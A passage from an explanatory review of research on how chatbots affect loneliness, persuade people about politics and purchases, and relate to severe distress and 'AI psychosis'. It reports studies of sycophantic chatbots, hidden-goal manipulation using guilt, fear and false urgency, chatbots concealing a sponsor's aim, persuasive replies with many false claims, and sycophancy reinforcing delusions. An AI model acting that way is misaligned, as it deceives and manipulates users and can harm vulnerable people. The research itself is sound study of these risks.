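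The loss of participants is a bigger worry. By the end of the break, 14% of the abstainers and 26% of the control group had stopped answering the main surveys. Pay may explain the difference, because abstainers could earn a bonus of $80 and controls only $5.71. By the follow-up, 442 of the original 625 participants remained, and the losses had reached 24% among abstainers and 34% among controls. If the controls who dropped out were mostly people too busy with friends to fill in a questionnaire, the remaining controls would be lonelier than the original group, and the break would look more helpful than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the end-of-break results to allow for the uneven losses and got similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.

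The trial was designed to detect effects of 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one it found for loneliness. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance tend to be exaggerated. Surveying the same people repeatedly made this trial more precise than one would expect from its number of participants, but the true effect could easily be half as large. On the other hand, about a fifth of the abstainers who finished the trial had broken the rules at least once, which would tend to make a real effect look smaller.

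A research grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants. The researchers report that they chose to study ChatGPT before they received the grant, and that OpenAI had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. The funding is less of a concern because the result doesn't favor OpenAI.

The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size. The result may also not apply to people who depend on ChatGPT too heavily to consider giving it up, because the trial excluded them.

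### How a productivity tool could make people lonelier

Social displacement happens when a technology replaces contact with other people. In the simplest version, people spend time with a chatbot that they would otherwise have spent with friends. This poorly explains what happened to people who used ChatGPT mostly for work and information.

Zhao and colleagues propose that AI also takes away reasons people have to talk to each other. A man who wants to know how long to roast a chicken might once have phoned his mother and heard how she was. If he asks ChatGPT, he gets a better answer, but the two of them don't talk. Some participants said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues instead. Earlier research cited in the paper found that even brief everyday exchanges can improve people's mood and sense of belonging.

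There was a plausible argument for the opposite result. If AI helps people finish their work sooner, they could spend the time they save with friends, and taking AI away should then make them work longer and socialise less. Neither happened. (This doesn't show that AI saves no time, because people may have put off some tasks for a fortnight or done them less well.)

The effect on loneliness was no larger among people who usually spent more time each day with AI, which is evidence against the idea that displacement depends mainly on hours of use. The effect was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because they had lost more of the habit of asking other people. But account age wasn't randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in many other ways.

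The researchers also examined whether changes in people's social lives after one week could explain their loneliness at the end. Their estimates suggest that extra time spent socialising reduced loneliness by 0.025 SD, and greater satisfaction with social contact by 0.054 SD. They estimated the two separately, so the figures may overlap and shouldn't be added. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because the researchers randomised the break and not the socialising. Someone whose mood lifted for another reason might both see more friends and feel less lonely.

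### A chatbot that always agrees

A chatbot could also make people less content with their friends, even without reducing the time they spend together. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* with two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to agree with users and support their views, and the other to stay neutral.

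To test the effect of a single conversation, the researchers first had 592 people each describe a personal problem, name someone they would normally take it to, and then discuss it with one of the chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand (by 0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (by 0.26 SD).

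The main trial lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 American adults. Some were given no chatbot, and the rest had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The researchers chose topics where a chatbot's agreement could do harm, such as wanting to end a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. This difference (0.20 SD) is equivalent to about one person in five giving a rating one point lower. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and felt about equally well understood by them.

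People who used the neutral version felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. Among those who used the sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that friends seem less satisfying when a chatbot comes close to matching them. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation, but it relies on associations between people's feelings and can't establish which came first. They also tested whether the chatbot had turned users against their friends by taking the users' side in quarrels. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more.

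The satisfaction result is tentative because the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The neutral chatbot was also more neutral than most products, because a second pass through the model removed any validating language left in its replies. This and the choice of topics probably made the contrast larger than a company would achieve by reducing flattery in an ordinary assistant. But the trial lasted only three weeks, and its chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. A product that stores information about its users for years might have a larger effect.

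People's preferences about whom to ask for advice also shifted. Participants still preferred friends and family to the AI, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Shi and colleagues report a similar shift in the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, where nobody had told ChatGPT to be sycophantic. Among people assigned to discuss personal matters, the preference for talking to a human about them fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among people assigned impersonal topics. In the same trial, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness or time with other people. Both trials suggest that a few weeks of personal conversations can change whom people would like to talk to before affecting whom they see.

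### Most people chose the flatterer

If sycophancy makes friends less satisfying, companies could let users switch it off. To test whether users would want to, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, in random order and without labels, then asked which one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

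Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging version more often praised its objectivity.

Each conversation lasted only three turns, so the study measured first impressions. In the three-week trial, however, participants kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more understanding and more helpful than the others, and they felt increasingly understood by it. Some people might still have tired of constant agreement after a month, but many users offered a menu of personalities would probably end up with the one that agrees with them.

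### A year of companion apps

No one has run a trial that assigns people to use a companion app for a year, so the evidence on effects over that length of time comes from surveys of people who chose to use one.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026). Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with one. Those whose main reason was companionship had lower wellbeing than others who used chatbots as intensively. The gap was about as large as that between single users and users with a partner, and it was larger among people who confided more in their chatbots.

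More intensive chatbot use overall was associated with higher wellbeing. However, the measure of intensity included how proud people felt of using chatbots, and cheerful people may express more enthusiasm about most things. The link disappeared among the 237 participants who shared their chat histories.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. The link between having few friends and lower wellbeing was just as strong among people who used chatbots this way, though it should have been weaker if chatbots made up for missing friends. Among intensive users, however, the link was weaker, whatever their purpose. The researchers read this as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefits of having friends, but the same pattern would appear if chatbots helped people with few friends the most. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations,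 nor can it support Stanford HAI's headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, even with the "may".

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots in the first survey did not directly predict their later wellbeing, after adjusting for their earlier wellbeing and later use. But people who used chatbots intensively in the second survey tended to have slightly lower wellbeing and to spend less time with others in person.

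The researchers estimated how much of this link between intensive use and lower wellbeing ran through in-person contact by multiplying two associations. Intensive use went with less contact (−0.17), and more contact went with higher wellbeing (about 0.14), which gives −0.17 × 0.14, or roughly −0.02. They write that reduced contact mainly explained the lower wellbeing, presumably because the remaining association was no longer statistically significant. But that association was −0.06, more than twice as large as the part that ran through contact, so on these numbers reduced contact accounts for a little over a quarter of the link.

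The team also measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so the data can't show whether chatbot use reduced it or people with little company turned to chatbots. 63% of participants never returned, many because they had left the recruitment website. Those who did return had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction relies on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

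Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

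Dunn and Folk found that people who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more over the next four months, and people who used chatbots more went on to feel more isolated. The second finding depends on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. Dunn thinks this broader sense of connection is harder to change. The link from use to loneliness may also be fragile, and she and Folk describe their analysis as exploratory.

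Isolation and chatbot use could each increase the other, but this would lead to a downward spiral only if the effects were strong enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an extra 1 SD of isolation leads to 0.1 SD more chatbot use, and an extra 1 SD of use leads to 0.1 SD more isolation. The first cycle then adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 SD of isolation, and the next adds 0.0001. At this strength, the cycle would die out almost at once for a typical user, though it could continue in someone who responds far more strongly.

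### Why the trials can disagree

De Freitas and colleagues found that chatting with a caring chatbot lowered loneliness compared with sitting alone or chatting with a duller chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without chatbots also lowered loneliness, compared with ordinary life with AI. These results don't conflict, because people in the second trial who stopped using AI could still phone a friend or walk over to a colleague's desk.

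The effects also last for different lengths of time. In the week-long experiment, a chat lowered loneliness by about 0.20 SD. If the relief lasted an hour, it would reduce a person's average loneliness over a 16-hour day by 0.20/16, or about 0.01 SD. It would have to last eight hours to match the 0.10 SD reduction from giving up AI. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions, chatbots and participants, but it shows how a person could feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier overall.

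Trials that compare chatbot designs can also disagree with trials that compare using a chatbot with not using one. Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's friendliness made no detectable difference to social health, as we would expect if friendly and distant chatbots replace phone calls to the same extent. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with their friends when they used neutral AI than when they used sycophantic AI. Their trial included people with no chatbot, but the researchers didn't survey this group each week about their social lives, so the trial doesn't show whether either kind of AI is better in this respect than none.

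Whether a chatbot's relief outweighs the human contact it displaces probably also depends on the user. Someone with nobody to phone has little human contact to lose, and an hour's relief may help her a lot. But she may also have the most to gain from talking to a stranger instead. Dunn says it is urgent to find out whether chatbots help severely lonely people, especially as technology companies are tempted to release products that could do good or harm.

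## Changing opinions and purchases through conversation

Developers can train or instruct chatbots to change what people believe or buy, a practice called engineered persuasion. Most of the chatbots in the loneliness trials were not promoting a particular conclusion. In experiments, chatbots designed to persuade have moved political opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale and nearly tripled the rate at which people picked a sponsored product. Their effects outside experiments are less clear.

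### Training a chatbot to change minds

A team from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities ran the largest experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. British adults rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

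To make the chatbots more persuasive, the team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. A company might train a similar model to predict users' approval, but this one predicted changes of belief. As in Chai's experiments, the chatbot drafted several replies at every turn, here at least 12, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. If someone worried that a higher minimum wage would close her local café, one draft might tell a story about a waiter, and another might cite job figures from earlier increases. The researchers didn't have to decide in advance which would work, because the reward model had learned from thousands of earlier attempts.

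The table shows how much each change added to a typical effect of about nine points:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model picks replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
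| Personalisation | 0.43 |

In relative terms, post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and instructions by up to 27%. The reward model may have helped commercial models less because their drafts were so similar that choosing the best one made little difference. With the reward model, a small open model rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the largest companies therefore can't stop other people from building a persuasive chatbot.

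An ordinary product update may matter more than any of these changes. The researchers tested two versions of GPT-4o that they believed to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training. The March 2025 version moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, more than the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the training for outsiders to tell what caused the difference. The newer version appears to be the late-March update, one of those Sam Altman later described as too sycophantic, but flattery doesn't obviously explain why it argued more successfully. Its advantage was largest when the researchers told it to use evidence, and it then made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation.

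### Personalisation added little

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization made chatbots at most one point more persuasive, though many people fear being persuaded by a chatbot that exploits what it knows about them. The researchers gave models a person's initial opinion and reasons, and trained some on demographic and political details as well. A profile may have added little because even chatbots without one could respond to whatever a person had just said.

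Matz and colleagues found larger effects. Messages that ChatGPT wrote to match people's personalities or political leanings were significantly more influential than generic ones. The two findings may not conflict, because this study used written messages, not conversations, and some of its results were people's own ratings of how persuasive a message was.

Repeated contact may change how people see a chatbot more than personalisation does. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Changes in how close people felt to it, and how competent and useful they found it, came mostly from repeated contact. The researchers did not test whether these changes made people easier to persuade about politics.

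### Information did most of the persuading

Supplying facts and evidence changed opinions most among the eight strategies in the 2025 experiments. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens without judgement and exchanges personal experiences, also did worse. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

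Many of the claims were false. Fact-checking software, which the researchers compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of them as accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use evidence. A chatbot that combined every method the team found effective would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

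False claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The false claims presumably appear because a chatbot that has to give dozens of facts runs out of good ones.

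A contest between AI and expert humans provides better evidence that the volume of information matters, because the researchers limited that volume experimentally. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn cash bonuses. AI still beat them by 4.6 points, but it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

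The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. The debaters had meanwhile practised against it, and its lead over them disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also made people feel less understood, and slower replies gave them more time to think of objections, so information may not explain the whole effect. Participants' sense that the other side had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation.

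Chatbots can also use their ability to persuade to correct false beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer a believer's particular objections. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so whether a chatbot corrects or spreads false beliefs depends on the goal someone sets for it.

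### Voters and candidates

Chatbots changed people's opinions less when the subject was a famous politician. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots promoted Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the promoted candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Effects reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the chatbots discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

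According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American election experiment involved 2,306 people, and similar experiments in Canada and Poland had similar results. Chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policies than when they discussed personalities. They also changed the views of a candidate's opponents more than those of existing supporters. In all three countries, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

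Chatbots used emotional appeals less often than factual arguments, and the emotional appeals were less persuasive. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* contrasts this with campaign emails and robocalls, which are meant to provoke fear, anger or hope.

Vargiu and Nai compare the shifts with those from political advertising, which changes votes by less than one percentage point. The comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' effect, because their shifts are measured in points of support out of 100, not in votes. A voter whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 will probably still vote for Trump.

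### Persuading people to act

Facts are less useful for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The chatbots raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

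The researchers tried eight strategies in the second study. Information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. A combination of strategies, including emotional appeals and help with planning when to act, raised signing most, by 23.7 points. All eight worked, so the choice of strategy mattered less than having the conversation.

The effects on signing came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. A chatbot can therefore help a campaign without changing anyone's mind. Across the experimental conditions, the researchers found no correlation between how much a chatbot changed opinions and how much it increased signing. But one study had only 15 conditions and the other eight, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

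In the debaters study, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers who had collected for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

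### Manipulation did not reliably work better

Google DeepMind has tested whether manipulative tactics make a chatbot more persuasive. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which was given a hidden goal. Others talked to a version that was given a hidden goal and also told to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. The rest read one-sided information cards.

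In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it only had a goal. Yet the two versions changed policy opinions and behaviour to a similar extent. In some other cases the instructions did increase the effect, for example by making people more likely to strengthen an existing investment preference or to switch from one supplement to another.

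Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while disparaging other people and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations. A chatbot might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective.

AI's advantage over the cards was clearest in the investment task and weakest in the supplement task, and Indian participants often responded differently from British and American ones. A company that finds its chatbot harmless in tests on American voters therefore still knows little about how it would affect Indian investors.

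### A fifth of the books were sponsored

In January and February 2026, Princeton researchers tested persuasion on shoppers by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*). The software randomly marked one in five of the books it displayed as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

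| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the sponsored books | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
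| The same, with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

(The third column is the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.)

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot had little effect on how often people chose sponsored books. They chose them more often when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and the effect was about equal across all five models.

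The chatbot was less persuasive when told to hide its aim, because it used fewer tactics. It still sold far more sponsored books than either version without persuasion, and only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias.

The result on labels matters most to anyone who hopes that disclosure will protect shoppers. Even with a warning at the start and a label on every sponsored book, more than half of participants chose one. Labels may still reduce such choices, since the published standard errors imply that their true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1. The researchers also tested the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, with different recruits, so participants were not randomly assigned to see labels or not.

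### A book or a dollar

To test whether people had chosen the sponsored books only to please the chatbot, Salvi and colleagues then offered everyone $1 in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people.

That conclusion is a little strong. The books cost $7.40 on average, and about two-thirds of participants gave theirs up for a dollar, so few people in any group wanted their book very much. The chatbot also picked sponsored books at random from those that matched a request, so the alternatives were probably about as suitable. The result shows that people did not regret being steered toward one of several similar books. They might regret it more if a sponsor paid a chatbot to recommend an expensive loan.

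The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points. The fall was just as large among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels all along, which suggests that they had read the labels without realising that the chatbot was arguing for the sponsor.

In these sales pitches, the chatbots used superlatives and emotional words for nearly every sponsored book and hardly any others, so the researchers could not tell how much this language helped. Success was most strongly associated with making other books less appealing, by attaching caveats to them or describing them flatly. Personalisation was also associated with more sales, unlike in politics. Shoppers have usually just told the chatbot what they like, so a sales line such as "you said you enjoy slow-burning mysteries"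 also gives them a reason to buy the book.

### Advertising in real chatbots

Salvi and colleagues note that companies have begun to put sponsored content into AI products after earlier calling chat advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that the ads would be labeled, would appear below answers without influencing them, and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. Google and Microsoft already sold advertising alongside AI answers in their search products. Anthropic said in February that Claude would remain ad-free.

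OpenAI's promise to keep advertising out of the answers matters more than the label. In the book experiment, showing sponsored products first had no clear effect on what people chose, but having the chatbot argue for those products more than doubled the share of choices that went to them. A labelled box below an answer is closer to showing sponsored products first.

Users would struggle to tell if a company broke such a promise, since most participants in the experiment noticed nothing. A company could also keep advertisers from influencing the answers but train its chatbot on data about which answers led to purchases. The chatbot might then learn to sell without anyone telling it to.

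### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Researchers pay people to take part in these experiments, and participants have set aside the time. In the 2025 experiments, they could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Velez and colleagues instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

Researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

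Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval that just touched zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have shifted support by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Covert persuasion had few chances to work. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to it had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of people still never saw a mention. Those who did usually got a passing remark, and the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even among people who received the intended argument from the covert version, the estimated effect was only 0.068 SD.

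The tenfold gap exaggerates the difference because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while most covert remarks came days or weeks before the final survey. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If 40% of the open conversation's effect lasted that long, it would be 0.14 SD, or about four times the covert effect. More of the effect disappears over longer periods. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the debaters study again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

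People who used the covert version were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would presumably lose more of them.

### Competing messages and a single default

Outside an experiment, people also hear opposing arguments. If two campaigns used equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, their effects might largely cancel out. None of these experiments exposed people to opposing chatbots at once, so the extent of this is unknown. Opponents can also try to discredit the chatbot itself. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT and found that warning them of its political bias made it less persuasive.

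But the argument from competition depends on several persuaders having similar reach. A company that changes its default model reaches all its users at once, and no rival can reply within the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that when campaigns all use the same few models, the companies that supply them can decide which positions the models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access.

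A model can become better at arguing without becoming slanted. The March version of GPT-4o was more persuasive when someone told it what to argue, so either side could use it. A slant in a chatbot's ordinary answers, by contrast, would favour one side everywhere.

The study of covert persuasion is the best available guide to how much such a slant could change opinions, and it suggests a small effect on any one issue. Its estimate of one percentage point would mean 10,000 more supporters for every million users, which could decide a close vote. However, the confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and people in the experiment faced arguments against their existing views. A company with a political aim would push everyone in the same direction, including the many who already agreed.

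The obstacles to political persuasion are weaker in shopping. Few people ask chatbots about elections, which made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in a week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Someone who asks which mattress to buy has already raised the subject and wants a recommendation. The effect also doesn't need to last as long. A campaign gains little if a voter it persuades in June changes her mind back by November, but a shop only needs its customer to stay persuaded until the return period ends.

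## Severe distress and sudden product changes

Most trials of chatbots and wellbeing have enrolled between a few hundred and 2,000 people, which is too few to detect rare, severe harms. Suppose a chatbot triggered psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions, in one user in 10,000. The chance that a trial of 2,000 people would include at least one case is 1 − 0.9999^2000, or about 18%. If the trial had no cases, the researchers could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 2,000. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 120,000 cases.

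In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, severe harm to 2% of participants would barely have changed the averages, and small benefits to everyone else could have offset that change.

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) note in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* that clinical trials of mental health chatbots tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions. The trials may therefore miss the people at greatest risk, so researchers have to look at company data, medical records and conversations to learn about rare harm.

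### OpenAI's count of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The company wrote detailed descriptions of three kinds of warning sign, had clinicians review them, and searched conversations for matches. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The last column multiplies the rates by that number.

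| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and mood) | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

(For suicide, the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.)

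The Decoder puts the number affected at about three million a week, roughly the sum of the three groups. But some users showed more than one sign, so adding the groups counts those users more than once.

OpenAI warns that a search for something so rare will produce false alarms. Suppose 5 users in every 10,000 are psychotic or manic, and the software detects 4 of them. If it also wrongly flags just 0.03% of everyone else, that adds 3 people, for a total of 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%. The estimate would be higher than the true rate of 0.05%, even though the software missed one person. OpenAI didn't publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't correct the estimate.

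These figures date from October 2025, and Varadarajan and colleagues were still citing the suicide figure in November 2026. If the rates had stayed the same, growth to 1.2 billion users would have raised the first group to 840,000 people. That is only a guess, since OpenAI said its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

The figures also measure how common distress is among users, not how much of it ChatGPT caused. People bring their troubles to a chatbot, as they do to a doctor. If 560,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, ChatGPT might have caused 60,000 of those cases, or it might have prevented 40,000 others. OpenAI would have counted 560,000 either way.

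### Psychiatric records

Doctors and journalists use "AI psychosis" for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen while someone is using a chatbot heavily. The term is not a diagnosis. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions involving AI and searched the centre's records to count them.

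*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers searched patients' notes for words such as "ChatGPT", kept patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, and had three people read the notes. They identified 73 patients. Chatbot use appeared to have contributed to psychosis in 28 and seemed neutral in 17. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no record of talking to a chatbot.

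Those first 28 patients were 0.013% of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care at the centre. The true share is probably higher, because cases go unrecorded when doctors don't ask about chatbots. The total also includes many patients without psychosis, who couldn't have counted as cases.

In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot had reinforced distorted ideas that the patient already had. According to Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, in only three did it seem to set off symptoms in someone who had none. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 whose chatbot use seemed neutral. Perhaps people are easier to sway before a delusion has become fixed, but doctors may also take a fuller history from new patients and so be more likely to hear about the chatbot.

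The researchers note that most cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, which they call more sycophantic, in May 2024. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o, because more than half of the study period came after the release, so most cases would have too even if they were spread evenly over time. The number of people using chatbots was also growing throughout the period.

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search, in which Danish psychiatrists checked the records of 53,974 patients. They judged that chatbots might have harmed 38 patients, 11 of whom had delusions. Those 11 are about 0.02% of all the patients, close to Vanderbilt's figure, though both figures depend on what doctors happened to record. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the study, considers chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

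Other psychiatrists have seen less of this. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) reports that John Torous, who treats psychosis in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading the news reports, but it never came. This is compatible with a real but rare effect. At Vanderbilt's rate, a clinic with 2,000 mental health patients would have about a one in four chance of seeing any cases, though the chance should be higher at a clinic specialising in psychosis.

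Records can't show whether the chatbot or the illness came first. Someone becoming manic may stop sleeping and spend the night talking to ChatGPT, so heavy use can be an early symptom. Often there are other causes as well. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, but not the main one. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that this evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could at least show the order of events.

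### How agreement can feed a delusion

The most plausible mechanism is sycophancy. If someone says the neighbours are sending coded messages through their porch light, a friend will probably look doubtful, but a chatbot trained to please may go along with the belief and ask what the messages say.

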